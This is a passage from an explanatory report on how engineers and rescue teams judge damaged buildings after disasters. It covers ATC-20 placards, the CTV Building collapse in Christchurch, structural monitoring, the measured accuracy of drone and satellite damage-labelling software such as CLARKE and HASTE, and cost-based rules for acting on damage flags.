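Planning in advance may help both groups. In Trainor and colleagues' interviews, the odds of acting were 54% lower among people without a family emergency plan, about the same difference as for a 38-point rise in the false alarm ratio. The plan may not have caused the difference, because careful people may be more likely both to make a plan and to take shelter. But the result is consistent with the advice to decide beforehand how to respond to alarms that nobody can check in time.

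Stating a probability will probably help rescuers too, since they also have to weigh a risk against the drawbacks of a precaution. With the earlier figures for the two losses, a rescue team should take precautions at any probability above 4.8%. The students' mistakes at around 20% suggest that the team could easily dismiss a flag that states "8%" as too weak to act on.

The lessons from the mistaken alerts apply most directly to drone flags, because they don't depend on who receives the warning. A team leader who passes flags on to crews has the same role as an emergency manager. If the software attaches a correct flag to the wrong address, one crew will avoid a stable building while another enters a dangerous one.

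## How do engineers settle whether a flagged building is stable or high risk?

An engineer usually has to inspect a flagged building to judge whether it can still carry its own weight and withstand the shaking it is likely to face. Inspection is needed because a damaged building may stand for years even if it is dangerous, whereas people know within about an hour of a tornado warning whether a tornado came. The engineer's judgment is normally better evidence than the flag, but it can also be wrong.

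### The three placards

Inspectors in the United States and several other countries follow ATC-20, a procedure from the Applied Technology Council, a non-profit engineering organisation in California. They post a coloured placard on each building they inspect. According to the council's *Placards and Evaluation Forms*, green ("inspected") means that the building is apparently safe, yellow means "restricted use" ("limited entry" until 1995), and red means "unsafe". For example, the owner of a yellow building might be allowed to use the front rooms but not the room under a cracked chimney. According to training slides in the SAARC Disaster Management Centre's *ATC 20 Building Safety Evaluation*, the owner or manager enforces the restrictions on a yellow building, while the local authority controls entry to a red one.

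Inspectors usually begin with a rapid evaluation. The Applied Technology Council's *ATC-20 Rapid Evaluation Safety Assessment Form* lists conditions to check for, including partial collapse, a building that has moved off its foundation, a leaning storey, damaged walls, and chimneys or parapets that could fall. Inspectors rate each condition as minor, moderate or severe, estimate the overall damage as a percentage, and note whether they went inside. They can also recommend a detailed evaluation by a structural or geotechnical engineer.

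Inspectors judge damage by its danger rather than its repair cost. In the training slides' example, a badly cracked ground-floor slab may be expensive to replace but is relatively harmless, while a few loose bricks above the main entrance are cheap to fix but could kill someone.

In a detailed evaluation, engineers examine the building more closely, inside and out. They also record the type of construction, such as timber frame, concrete frame or unreinforced masonry, on the Applied Technology Council's *ATC-20 Detailed Evaluation Safety Assessment Form*. The type matters because some structures crack and lean long before they fall, while others give little warning.

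If doubt remains, or if the owner wants to reopen a restricted building, an engineer can study the drawings, uncover hidden parts and calculate the remaining strength. The owner then arranges repairs, and the authority lifts the restriction once it is satisfied with them. Demolition requires a separate decision, even for a building with a red placard.

The share of placards that later change colour would be a poor measure of how often inspectors are wrong, because a placard may also go from red to green after a repair or from green to red after an aftershock. Yellow placards make it hard to score a drone's flags. If a drone flags a building as likely to collapse and the inspector restricts one room because of a loose chimney, the flag was wrong about the collapse, but the building does contain a danger.

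### Disagreement between inspectors

Inspectors can reach different findings about the same structure. Moore, Phares and colleagues tested this for the U.S. Federal Highway Administration in *Reliability of Visual Inspection for Highway Bridges* (2001). They had 49 bridge inspectors from 25 states carry out ten inspection tasks on seven bridges, using the same information, instructions and tools. Routine inspections rate the condition of each part of a bridge from 0 to 9, and in these the inspectors gave the same part up to five different ratings.

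Moore and colleagues predicted that 68% of ratings would fall within one point of the average and 95% within two. If the ratings follow a normal curve, as these figures suggest, two inspectors who rate the same part will differ by two points or more in over a quarter of cases. Ratings seemed to vary with the inspectors' eyesight, the light and how much they feared the traffic. Even in more thorough visual inspections, inspectors were unlikely to find local defects such as cracks.

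UTRC, a university transport research centre in New York, later described this study as the only available measure of how reliable highway bridge inspectors are. The study offers only indirect evidence about placards. Inspectors who choose between three colours may agree more often than those who choose between ten ratings, but after an earthquake they may be tired, hurried and unfamiliar with the type of building. Nepal's guidelines include photographs of damaged local buildings, each matched to the recommended placard, to reduce disagreement between inspectors.

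Engineers' errors affect what a team should do after a building is cleared. In the middle district of the earlier example, the drone flags 270 buildings, of which 90 are dangerous. Suppose an engineer recognises 90% of the dangerous ones and wrongly calls 10% of the safe ones high risk. The engineer will then clear 171 buildings as stable, of which nine (5.3%) are dangerous. This is slightly above the 4.8% threshold for taking precautions.

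If a second, equally accurate engineer checks those 171 buildings and makes independent errors, only about 0.6% of the buildings that both engineers clear will be dangerous. But their errors may not be independent. If both look for cracks, both may miss a weakness that has not yet caused any.

### The CTV Building

The Canterbury Television (CTV) Building in Christchurch, New Zealand, was a six-storey concrete office building designed in the 1980s. On 4 September 2010, a magnitude 7.1 earthquake struck about 40 kilometres west of the city. The building stayed in use until 22 February 2011, when it collapsed in another earthquake, killing 115 people. The Canterbury Earthquakes Royal Commission's *From the September earthquake to the February earthquake* describes at least six inspections of the building between the two earthquakes.

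| Date | Inspectors | What they examined | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 September | A council official, a chartered engineer and two others | The exterior | No damage, green placard |
| 7 September | Three council building officers, without an engineer | Part of the interior and exterior | No obvious structural damage, green placard kept |
| 29 September | David Coatsworth, a structural engineer whom the building manager had hired | The interior and exterior, for about four hours | Minor structural damage, no evidence of structural failure |
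| 19 October, after a magnitude 5.0 aftershock | Coatsworth | A general look around | Two cracks possibly wider, building "structurally sound" |
| 27 December, after aftershocks under the city centre | A council inspector's team | The exterior | Green placard |
| 27 December | Two urban search and rescue members | The exterior, from street level | 0–1% damage, no need for an engineer |

The officers who visited on 7 September knew that this kind of assessment required an engineer. They told a man they took to be the building manager to get one urgently, but did not write this on the form. Within an hour, the manager of the television station emailed his staff that "3 engineers" had found the building in good condition, wrongly describing the officers as engineers and leaving out their advice.

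The Commission's findings suggest that a weakness in the design and an unexpectedly strong load contributed more to the building's collapse than mistakes in the inspectors' assessment did.

### Assessment, design and load

The Commission found that the officers should not have confirmed the green placard without an engineer, but it could not be certain that an engineer would have changed the placard to yellow. Coatsworth had 40 years' experience, looked at every column and inspected about 70 of the 120 joints between beams and columns. Most of the cracks he measured in the main walls were less than 0.2 millimetres wide. The Commission called his inspection competent and the most thorough of all those it considered.

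One expert witness, the structural engineering professor John Mander, disagreed. He argued that the building should have received a red placard after September because of its visible and hidden damage. He thought its "liveliness", the witnesses' word for how its floors moved, should have warned the inspectors. Mander also argued that such strong shaking justified a red placard without any inspection. Brian Kehoe, a Californian structural engineer who gave evidence for Coatsworth, did not accept this, saying that buildings are usually stronger than their design requires. The Commission thought it unlikely that Coatsworth had missed significant damage but could not rule it out.

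The evidence that the building was still sound in January is weaker. Occupants reported that cracks had grown and the floors moved more after the December aftershocks. The building manager tried to reach Coatsworth, found his office closed for the holidays and did not arrange another inspection. One tenant asked the council to inspect a cracked column on 5 January, but withdrew the request two days later after speaking to the manager.

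The design weakness was more serious than anything Coatsworth saw. Engineers call a structure ductile if it can bend and crack a lot before it loses its strength. In a ductile concrete building, damage is obvious well before collapse. The CTV Building's columns and joints lacked the steel details that make concrete ductile, so the building could collapse with little warning. The absence of large cracks was therefore much weaker evidence of safety than it would have been in a ductile building.

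Coatsworth could have found the weakness from the structural drawings, but only by studying them closely. He asked for them, but the earthquake had disordered the council's files, and he went ahead without them. The drawings became available after he had sent his report. The manager saw them at the council office but did not tell Coatsworth, who had not asked him to. Coatsworth accepted that the drawings would probably have shown him the inadequate connections between the floors and the main group of walls. Kehoe thought they might not have changed Coatsworth's opinion.

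Some damage can also be invisible. Nigel Priestley, another expert witness, explained that a crack only two millimetres wide might mean that the steel mesh in a floor had broken, and that floor coverings could hide the crack. Cracks in columns can open during an earthquake and almost close afterwards under the building's weight.

The third factor was the load. Engineers in Christchurch generally assumed that a building without significant damage after September could survive another earthquake of similar or lower intensity. This assumption had some basis, because the September shaking in the city centre was close to the level that designers of new buildings had to allow for. The February earthquake had a lower magnitude, 6.3, but was much closer to the city and shook the centre harder. Coatsworth had not expected this, and nobody had told him how strong aftershocks were likely to be.

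The Department of Building and Housing's *Experts identify critical factors in CTV collapse* (2012) summarises a government investigation that found the critical factors were intense shaking, non-ductile columns and the asymmetrical wall layout. Fenwick and Bradley conclude in *Collapse of the Canterbury Television (CTV) Building* that columns in the south-west corner probably failed first, although several other parts could have contributed.

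Coatsworth may well have been right in October to find the building "stable", if that meant it could survive a repeat of the September shaking. But he did not have enough information to say whether hundreds of people could safely work there for years. The Canterbury Earthquakes Royal Commission concluded that inspectors need to look for damage in the first days after an earthquake, but that this cannot be the only basis for deciding whether people should occupy such a building in the long term. In a later volume, it identified a "significant gap" in how the system dealt with buildings that had received a green placard.

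The six reassuring inspections of the CTV Building may have been little more informative than one, because all of the inspectors looked for visible damage and none checked the design. More inspections of the same kind could have revealed new cracks but not the missing steel.

### Risk marks for rescuers

Rescuers need to know whether they can work in or beside a damaged structure for a few hours, which is a narrower question than an owner's. American search and rescue teams therefore use separate marks, in white or orange so that nobody confuses them with the green, yellow and red placards.

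Under the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Urban Search & Rescue Structures Specialist Field Operations Guide* (2021), a structures specialist, the engineer on a rescue team, draws a box about two feet square near each entrance and marks the building as low, medium or high risk for rescue operations. Low risk means that further collapse is unlikely. Medium risk means significant damage that may need props or monitoring, and high risk means that the building may collapse suddenly. Rescuers may still search a high-risk building from a distance, but they may need a lot of time to reduce the danger before attempting a rescue inside.

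A building that has collapsed completely, with its floors lying on top of each other, can count as low risk for rescuers because little of it is left to fall. It would still be unsafe to live in, so an engineer could correctly mark it as low risk and also post a red placard on it.

The guide tells specialists to focus on how much heavy material could still fall and to distinguish ductile structures from brittle ones. Timber-framed buildings tend to fail slowly and noisily, while concrete frames without ductile details can fail suddenly. Partial collapses are the hardest to assess, and the guide says specialists may not be able to judge them precisely.

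### Monitoring during a rescue

Because a building can change while people are inside, teams also watch it for movement. FEMA's *Structural Collapse Technician* (2000), a training course from the US emergency management agency, teaches rescuers to interpret cracks in concrete and masonry. Surveying instruments can track marked points on a wall, tiltmeters can detect further leaning, and gauges can show whether a crack is widening. A lean of 0.1 degrees moves the top of a ten-metre wall by about 17 millimetres.

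Teams may have to begin without these instruments. *Use of structural monitoring equipment*, guidance from Britain's National Fire Chiefs Council, warns that specialist monitoring equipment is scarce and takes time to obtain and set up. It recommends considering such equipment especially for long incidents.

Someone must also decide how much movement should trigger an evacuation, which is the same problem as setting any other alarm threshold. Suppose, with invented figures, that a team measures ten points on a wall once a minute, and that random errors in the readings have a standard deviation of one millimetre. If the alarm sounds whenever a reading is more than three millimetres from its starting value, the team can expect about 19 false alarms in 12 hours from a wall that never moves.

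Raising the limit to five millimetres would eliminate almost all of these false alarms, but a brittle column might move less than that before it fails, so the team could lose its only warning. Requiring two consecutive readings beyond three millimetres in the same direction would also prevent nearly all of them, and would delay a true alarm by only a minute.

Other false alarms last longer than a minute. Concrete expands by about a hundredth of a millimetre per metre for each degree Celsius, so a 20-metre wall that warms by 15 degrees in the sun grows by about three millimetres. A tripod can sink into soft ground, and a crane or a passing lorry can shake the instrument. The team can check for some of these causes by measuring an undamaged building nearby or comparing the readings with those taken at the same time the day before. No single limit would suit every building, because an amount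 of movement that is safe for a timber frame could mean that a brittle concrete one is about to collapse.

The evacuation signal has to be simple enough for people to obey without discussion, so the evidence has to be weighed before it sounds, as with an instruction to a pilot to climb. In the Army Corps guide, three short blasts on an air horn, each lasting one second, mean that everyone should leave. One long blast of three seconds means that they should stop work and be quiet, and a long blast followed by a short one means that they can resume.

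Teams disagree less about the need for monitoring after an earthquake than after other disasters. According to Fire Engineering's *Assessing Structural Collapse from Acts of Terror*, the main question for rescuers is whether a damaged structure has reached its final state or will continue to collapse. Fire Engineering's *Urban Search and Rescue and Structural Collapse* suggests that a building still standing after a bomb will probably stay up, because the rescuers' weight is small compared with what it has already survived. It makes exceptions for fires, which continue to weaken a structure, and for earthquakes, because an aftershock may strike while rescuers are inside.

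The partial collapse of an apartment tower in Surfside, Florida, on 24 June 2021 shows that what remains of a building can be dangerous even without an earthquake. NIST, the US standards institute that investigated, traced the collapse to the pool deck, which failed and damaged connections in the tower as it broke away. Part of the tower remained standing above the searchers. On 1 July, officials stopped the search for most of the day because of signs of movement, including a large hanging column that had shifted 6 to 12 inches. Demolition crews brought down the rest of the tower three days later, so nobody can know whether it would have fallen on the searchers.

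### How long a finding of "stable" lasts

A finding of "stable" applies to a particular use of the building, a particular load and a limited time. Under the Army Corps guide, specialists write their team's name, the date and the time beside the box. They add an entry after each later assessment and can replace the mark when conditions change, for example after an aftershock.

The guide gives the example of a medium-risk building with a gas leak, marked at 1:10 in the afternoon. Rescuers should not enter until someone has dealt with the gas, after which the team crosses out the warning. The warning was correct when the team wrote it, even though a later visitor would find no gas. Similarly, a leaning wall can be correctly flagged and later found stable because a crew has propped it up. If an engineer correctly clears a building and an aftershock then breaks its columns, the earlier finding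 no longer applies.

How long people stay in a building matters because aftershocks continue for months or years, though they become less frequent. Their rate falls roughly in inverse proportion to the time since the main earthquake, a pattern that the seismologist Fusakichi Omori described in 1894. By this rule, someone who was in the CTV Building continuously from the date of Coatsworth's report until the collapse, 32 to 171 days after the September earthquake, could expect about 40 times as many aftershocks as a rescue team that spent one hour inside on the day after it. Office workers who were inside for a quarter of that period could still expect about ten times as many as the rescue team. The risk of entering a building could therefore be acceptable for an hour's rescue but too high for months of work.

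Words such as "safe" and "stable" do not convey these limits. Coatsworth told the Commission that he avoids "safe" because it is too broad and imprecise, but he accepted that by calling the building structurally sound he had in effect told the manager that people could occupy it. An engineer who clears a flagged building for a rescue team could state the limits by writing "low risk for a two-hour search, exterior and ground floor inspected, reassess after any aftershock". If the team passes on only the word "stable", the next crew may use the finding for a purpose the engineer never considered.

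## How accurate are damage flags from drones, and how are they used?

Drone teams at recent disasters collected between 47 and 369 gigabytes of images a day, more than specialists at the scene could examine, according to *Deploying Rapid Damage Assessments from sUAS Imagery for Disaster Response* (Manzini, Perali and Murphy, 2025). Software such as CLARKE, from Texas A&M University, can label the damage in these images within minutes. Manzini, Johnson and colleagues (2026) say in *Key Findings for Small UAS for Post-Disaster Damage Assessment from the CURSE'26* that they know of only one drone-based system besides CLARKE that has assessed damage during a real disaster.

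CLARKE rates the damage visible from above. It does not estimate whether a building will collapse, so its labels are not the same as an engineer's finding that a building is stable or high risk.

### From photographs to labels

The drone team photographs an area from directly overhead, then uses mapping software on a laptop to stitch the photographs into one image. Every point in this image has a latitude and longitude. The team sends the image to a data manager over a wireless connection, or carries it on a memory card or drive to the nearest base.

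The data manager runs CLARKE on the image and the outlines of known buildings, which come from a public Microsoft dataset. In the version Manzini and colleagues describe, a neural network assigns a damage category to each pixel, and the software adds up the pixels inside each outline to choose one label for the building. CLARKE also labels roads, using road lines from OpenStreetMap, a free online map.

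The building labels follow the Joint Damage Scale, which has four levels: "no damage", "minor damage", "major damage" and "destroyed". A fifth label, "un-classified", marks outlines with no visible building or debris. CLARKE does not label buildings that are missing from the outlines, so a building without a label may still be damaged.

GPS errors often misalign the building outlines and the drone images. The data manager checks the labels and can shift the outlines by hand before sending the results to emergency managers as maps, spreadsheets of addresses and other files. The drone team, the data manager and the emergency managers usually have no direct contact, so an emergency manager may see a label without learning that the photographs were dark or the outlines out of place.

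### The 2024 hurricanes

Emergency managers in Florida first received CLARKE's labels after Hurricanes Debby and Helene in 2024. The system labelled 415 buildings in rural residential areas in about 18 minutes of computing. Manzini, Perali and colleagues (2025), in *Challenges and Research Directions from the Operational Use of a Machine Learning*, report that they waited about a day for the images each time, mainly because of poor connections.

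At Dekle Beach, on the Florida coast, the drone team reduced the resolution of its image to send it sooner. Each pixel then covered about 25 centimetres of ground, compared with 2 to 5 centimetres in typical drone images. The researchers judged CLARKE's labels for this image invalid and did not pass them on. When they later ran CLARKE on the full-resolution image, 82.6% of the buildings received a different label. Even at full resolution, correcting misaligned building outlines changed 39.1% of the labels. These percentages match 38 and 18 of the 46 buildings whose outlines the researchers corrected.

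The researchers did not measure how accurate either set of labels was, and a changed label is not necessarily wrong. But if the two sets differ for 82.6% of buildings, at least one set must be wrong for 41% or more of the buildings. The human check worked here because the people checking knew what kind of image the model needed. An emergency manager who received the same labels directly might not have noticed a problem.

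### The F1 score

The researchers trained the 2024 model on 17,624 buildings from six disasters and tested it on 4,092 buildings from four others. Its macro F1 was 0.554, compared with 0.175 for random labels. F1 combines a category's positive predictive value and sensitivity into one score between 0 and 1, which is high only if both are high. Macro F1 averages this score over all categories, so rare categories count as much as common ones.

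With only two categories, dangerous and safe, the F1 for danger is (2 × hits) / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses). The invented drone in the earlier example has an F1 of 0.15 in the first district, 0.49 in the second and 0.82 in the third, although its sensitivity and false positive rate are the same in all three. An F1 from one disaster is therefore a poor guide to another in which a different share of buildings is damaged. The formula also gives a miss the same weight as a false alarm, which is wrong for a team that considers a miss 20 times as bad.

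Satellite researchers have the same difficulty. In *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging*, Cioppa, Blua and colleagues (2026) argue that evaluating methods by a single overall score is theoretically fragile. They also find that methods still perform poorly on disasters and regions not in their training data.

### The May 2026 exercise

On 19 May 2026, Florida State University ran an exercise in which drone teams in Florida and Missouri sent images to an office in Tallahassee, as they would after a disaster. CLARKE, now with a different model, labelled 320 buildings and 50.5 kilometres of road on nine maps, taking an average of 3.5 minutes per map.

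CLARKE scored a micro F1 of 0.834 on buildings. When each building gets exactly one label, micro F1 equals the share of all labels that are correct, so this score corresponds to 267 correct labels and 53 wrong ones.

Only 31 of the 320 buildings were damaged, so someone who labelled every building "no damage" without looking at the images could have scored as high as 0.90 (289 ÷ 320), or somewhat less if some of the other 289 outlines contained no building. The micro F1 would have been the same whether CLARKE's 53 errors included all 31 damaged buildings or none of them, so it provides almost no information about how well CLARKE detects damage.

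The results support only the claim that CLARKE had no obvious breakdown on mostly intact buildings in Missouri, where it had not been trained. Manzini and colleagues conclude more broadly that its building assessment is "mature" and should perform well in unfamiliar places, although they acknowledge that the exercise was not a realistic test of the model.

Some of these errors matter to rescue teams. CLARKE labelled a long factory "un-classified", possibly because large commercial buildings and apartment blocks are rare in its training data. It also mislabelled buildings in shadow, which pilots can partly avoid by flying near midday. None of the ten disasters in the dataset used to develop CLARKE was an earthquake, so an apartment block in an earthquake-damaged city differs from most of the buildings in its training data in both building type and disaster type.

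The results for roads were much worse. CLARKE flagged 35.3% of the road length as damaged. The researchers expected about 5%, mostly because of vegetation and construction work. Even if CLARKE found all of that 5%, only about one flagged kilometre in seven was correct. On one short map, it labelled nearly 80% of the road length "total damage". The main cause seems to have been that the road lines did not match the image, so the software assessed the ground beside the road. Shadows and dark tar also produced false flags. Manzini and colleagues conclude that the road assessment is not ready for use in real disasters.

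Uploading the images took roughly an hour, far longer than labelling them. Running CLARKE on a laptop beside the drone team would save most of that time, but the team might then have nobody who could check the labels properly. Manzini and colleagues think the check requires someone skilled in machine learning, and they warn that developers could be legally liable if people are harmed because of unchecked labels.

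### What users ask for and expect

Before the 2025 hurricane season, the researchers trained 91 emergency practitioners from 57 agencies to use CLARKE's results. The practitioners asked only one question about model evaluation and were more interested in whether the results would fit the tools they already used. Of the 21 who answered a survey afterwards, nine expected to use the system that season, 11 said "maybe" and one said "no".

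In their paper on the 2026 exercise, Manzini and colleagues remark that emergency managers expect the results they receive to be correct. The researchers did not measure this expectation.

Neither observation measures over-trust. People who ask nothing about accuracy may still look at the photograph before acting on a label. The trainers had also explained the system's limitations and the usual direction of its errors, so people may have had fewer questions. A two-hour online course from Texas A&M in September 2025 also covered the system's "limitations and blind spots" and ended with a written test. If the data manager's check works well, managers may be right to expect correct labels.

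To measure over-trust, researchers would have to record how managers acted on labels that someone later checked on the ground. Manzini and colleagues wrote in 2025 that they had not yet meaningfully measured the system's impact.

Managers' preferences are better documented than their decisions. Manzini and Gottron, in *AI Decision Support for Rapid Post-Disaster Damage Assessment*, report that managers in tabletop exercises strongly preferred maps of suggested routes. CLARKE works out these routes from its road labels, which were its least accurate output in the 2026 exercise. A manager looking at a suggested route cannot easily tell when a false flag has ruled out a shorter one.

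In one case, agencies acted on wrong damage assessments that people had made from drone images without software. *Now you see it, Now you don't* (Manzini, Tripathi and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 National Academies study of the aftermath of Hurricane Laura in Lake Charles, Louisiana. Agencies there had treated drone images as a substitute for inspections on the ground. People misjudged the damage, and houses that could have been repaired were demolished at great cost. The agencies then rejected virtual inspections for future disasters, giving up whatever benefit a more careful use of the images might have had.

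### Disagreement between image readers

Researchers trained and tested CLARKE on labels from people looking at aerial images, not from inspectors on the ground. Its scores therefore measure how often it agrees with those people, and people often disagree about the same building.

Manzini and colleagues compared damage labels that people had assigned to drone and satellite images of 15,814 buildings after three hurricanes, using the Joint Damage Scale for both. The labels differed for 29% of the buildings even when the researchers chose whichever satellite image best matched the drone label, and for 32% when they chose the one closest in time.

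Labels from two satellite images of the same building differed only 7.4% of the time, which suggests that the type of image matters more than ordinary inconsistency. But reviewers looked at all of a building's satellite images together, which probably made those labels more consistent.

People generally saw less damage in the satellite images. A building labeled "major damage" from drone images was more than twice as likely to be labeled "no damage" or "minor damage" from satellite images as "major damage". The two sources gave similar numbers of destroyed buildings. Drone images show finer detail, so their labels may be more accurate, but the researchers had no ground inspections to check this.

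Having a second person check the labels does not remove all the errors. *Looks Can be Deceiving* (Manzini, Perali and colleagues, 2026) studied labels from 187 annotators, most of them high-school students. One reviewer checked each image, and a committee then made the final decision. The table shows how often the committee changed a label that the reviewer had already approved or corrected.

| Source of image | Approximate size of a pixel on the ground | Labels the committee changed after the first review |
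|---|---|---|
| Drone | 3 cm | 6.9% |
| Crewed aircraft | 15 cm | 14.1% |
| Satellite | 30 cm | 20.9% |

The committee could also be wrong, so these are not error rates. For the aircraft and satellite images, the committee mostly changed labels that the reviewer had left alone. It usually agreed with the changes the reviewer had made. A person who checks existing labels, as CLARKE's data manager does, may therefore be more likely to miss a wrong label than to change a correct one to a wrong one. People with automated aids similarly accepted wrong diagnoses, although here the original labels came from other people.

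### Satellite maps of Venezuela

Satellites can cover a whole city at once, but in less detail than drones. HASTE, from Microsoft's AI for Good Research Lab, maps damage from satellite images, and sometimes from aerial ones. An analyst labels some examples in images of the new disaster. HASTE then trains a small model on them and applies it to the remaining buildings, so it does not depend on a model trained on past disasters (Robinson, Ortiz and colleagues, *HASTE*, 2026).

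After earthquakes struck the Venezuelan coast in June 2026, the lab used HASTE to map about 72,000 buildings. Clouds hid 3,000 of them, which the map marked as unknown. HASTE flagged 8,400 as damaged, or 12% of those it could assess. Robinson and colleagues give no accuracy figures for this map but do for several others.

| Map | Source of the comparison | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
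|---|---|---|---|
| Black River, Jamaica, hurricane, 2025 | People's reading of the images | 96% | 82% |
| Montego Bay, Jamaica, hurricane, 2025 | People's reading of the images | 86% | 71% |
| Toamasina, Madagascar, cyclone, February 2026 | People's reading of the images | 97% | 79% |
| Rolling Fork, Mississippi, tornado, 2023 (before HASTE) | Field data | 80% | 86% |

In the first three rows, people judged the buildings from images. They and the software would both have missed any damage that was invisible from above, so those misses would not have lowered the measured sensitivity. The Rolling Fork figures are better evidence because they come from assessments on the ground, but tornado damage is often easy to see from the air.

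An older map of damage from the 2023 earthquakes in Turkey did much worse when Anu Ramachandran and colleagues independently tested it against ground data on health facilities. Robinson and colleagues report that its sensitivity was only 43% and its false positive rate was 6%. One reason for the poor result was that the software did not count rubble that had fallen outside a building's outline.

With these figures, a flag would multiply the odds of damage by about seven, but the absence of a flag would divide them by only about 1.6. If 10% of the buildings were damaged, 44% of flagged buildings and 6.3% of unflagged ones would be damaged. If all the damaged buildings were also dangerous, 6.3% would exceed the 4.8% threshold from the earlier example, so a rescue team should take precautions even at unflagged buildings. Health facilities may differ from homes, and the lab has changed its methods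 since 2023. But the test shows that even when a map produces few false alarms, the absence of a flag can be weak evidence that a building is safe.

### Visible damage and the risk of collapse

Even a perfectly accurate label for visible damage would not be enough to judge whether a building might collapse. CLARKE's photographs are taken from straight above, so they mostly show roofs and do not show columns, interiors or foundations. An earthquake can crush the ground floor of a building and leave its roof almost intact. Robinson and colleagues warn that HASTE's maps also leave out interior damage under an intact roof.

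The Joint Damage Scale also includes conditions that have little to do with collapse, as these examples show.

| Condition of the building | Likely label | What an engineer might find |
|---|---|---|
| Broken ground-floor columns under an intact roof | No damage | High risk |
| Missing roof tiles on a sound frame | Minor damage | Stable |
| A sound house surrounded by flood water | Major damage | Stable, if the water has not weakened the foundations |
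| Floors lying flat on top of each other | Destroyed | Low risk for rescuers, because little is left to fall |

The CTV Building in Christchurch looked undamaged from the street after the September 2010 earthquake and would probably have received a "no damage" label. Photographs from above would not have shown the steel missing from its columns and joints.

The difference between visible damage and danger can matter a lot to a rescue team. Suppose, with invented figures, that software identifies visible damage perfectly in the middle district, where 100 of the 1,000 buildings are dangerous. If 60 of the dangerous buildings and 180 of the safe ones have visible damage, the software will flag 240 buildings, a quarter of which are dangerous. It will also miss 40 dangerous buildings, or 5.3% of the 760 without a flag. Its F1 score would be 1.0 for visible damage but 0.35 for danger.

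Nobody can work out how accurate the flags are from images alone. Manzini and Gottron report that their team is comparing drone data with FEMA's ground assessments from Hurricane Ian, which should show how well labels from the air match the damage people found on the ground. To learn how well the labels predict collapse risk after an earthquake, researchers would also need engineers' findings on buildings with and without visible damage.

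## How should a response team act on a drone flag before it is resolved?

A rescue team usually has to decide what to do about a flagged building before an engineer can reach it. Research on alarms, trust and inspections suggests a procedure, though researchers have tested some parts of it only in laboratories and other parts not at all. Which procedure to choose depends first on how much harm or delay each way of responding to flags would cause.

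### The cost of each policy

In the middle one of the three invented districts, a drone surveys 1,000 buildings, 100 of them dangerous. It flags 270, and 90 of these flags are correct. Suppose an unneeded precaution counts as a loss of 1 and an omitted one as a loss of 19, slightly less than in the earlier examples, so that the threshold for taking precautions is a chance of danger of exactly 5%. If the team follows every flag, it takes 180 unneeded precautions and enters, without precautions, the ten dangerous buildings the drone missed, for a total loss of 180 + (10 × 19) = 370.

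| Invented figures, 1,000 buildings per district | Base rate 2% | Base rate 10% | Base rate 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow every flag | 234 | 370 | 880 |
| Treat every building as high risk | 980 | 900 | 600 |
| Answer a random third of the flags | 331 | 1,390 | 5,360 |
| Ignore the flags and enter every building | 380 | 1,900 | 7,600 |

Following the flags is clearly best in the middle district. Answering a random third of them costs nearly four times as much.

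The team needs only a rough estimate of how much worse it is to omit a needed precaution than to take an unneeded one. Following the flags is the best policy in this district if the omission is between 2 and 72 times as bad. Below that range the team should ignore the flags, and above it the team should take precautions at every building, flagged or not.

The base rate of dangerous buildings matters more. If it is 40%, then 7.7% of the unflagged buildings are dangerous, which is above the 5% threshold. Taking precautions at every building then costs 600, compared with 880 for following the flags. With this drone and these costs, the team should follow the flags if between about 1.2% and 30% of the buildings are dangerous.

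Engineers can estimate whether a district's base rate of dangerous buildings is above or below 30% by inspecting 20 buildings chosen at random. If the team takes precautions everywhere when five or more of the 20 prove dangerous, it will choose the wrong policy about 4% of the time when the base rate is 10% and about 5% when it is 40%. Mistakes are more likely when the base rate is close to 30%, but there the two policies work almost equally well.

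The team can also estimate the base rate from the share of buildings flagged. In the middle district, the drone flags 27% of buildings. Subtracting the false positive rate (20%) and dividing by the difference between the sensitivity and the false positive rate (70 percentage points) gives a base rate of 10%. This method is quick, but a small error in the false positive rate can change the result a lot. If shadows or old cracks had raised the false positive rate to 25%, the same number of flags would imply a base rate of only 3%.

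### Where to send scarce inspectors

When engineers are scarce, precautions last longer and do more harm. If an unneeded precaution does 3 units of harm instead of 1, the threshold for staying out rises to about 14%. The team should still stay out of flagged buildings in the middle district, where a third of flags are true. In the first district only 8.4% are true, so the team should enter flagged buildings there in this case.

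The team also has to choose which buildings the engineers visit first. Suppose the engineers' findings are always right and a precaution again counts as a loss of 1. In the middle district, a visit to a flagged building has a two-in-three chance of ending an unneeded precaution, which avoids an average loss of 0.67. A visit to an unflagged building has a 1-in-73 chance of preventing a loss of 19, which avoids an average loss of 0.26. The engineers should therefore start with the flagged buildings.

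In the third district, the team is already staying out of every building as a precaution, so an engineer helps most by clearing stable ones. The engineer should start with the unflagged buildings, because 92% of them are stable, compared with 25% of the flagged ones.

This calculation leaves out some good reasons to visit a dangerous building early. For example, an engineer might have a crew prop up a wall that could fall onto the street, or might find a safe way to reach someone inside.

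### When people may be trapped inside

If people may be trapped, let *w* be the expected harm to them from an hour's delay, measured in units of the harm done by one ordinary unneeded precaution. It depends on how likely it is that someone is alive inside. A voice from the rubble raises *w* sharply, while an office that was empty when the earthquake struck has a *w* near zero.

The delay adds *w* to the loss from staying out of a stable building and reduces the advantage of staying out of a dangerous one from 19 to 19 − *w*. The threshold for staying out therefore becomes (1 + *w*)/20, so each unit of *w* raises it by five percentage points. In the middle district, where a flagged building has a 33% chance of being dangerous, the team should go in if *w* exceeds about 5.7.

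Teams can often enter with extra precautions rather than wait or enter normally. They might send in two people instead of six, post a lookout and keep an exit clear. Suppose such measures add a loss of 0.1 and prevent 60% of the harm a dangerous building would do.

| Expected cost at one flagged building, middle district | No one inside (*w* = 0) | Someone may be inside (*w* = 3) | Someone is probably inside (*w* = 8) |
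|---|---|---|---|
| Stay out for an hour | 0.67 | 3.67 | 8.67 |
| Enter with partial precautions | 2.63 | 2.63 | 2.63 |
| Enter normally | 6.33 | 6.33 | 6.33 |

Partial precautions become the best choice when *w* is above about 2, which is far below the value at which it would make sense to enter without them. The 60% figure is a guess, and a lookout may be little help in a brittle concrete building that could collapse without warning.

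### Flags that show how likely the danger is

One proposed way to help people respond better to uncertain alarms is to replace the single alarm with two or more levels that show how likely the danger is. In *Likelihood Alarm Displays*, Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz (1988) gave people a tracking task and a second task, which was to judge whether a set of four numbers contained a signal. An automated monitor indicated how likely a signal was. The displays could help people divide their attention and did not necessarily add to their mental load. But only four people took part, and the graded alarm was better than a simple one only when they were busy.

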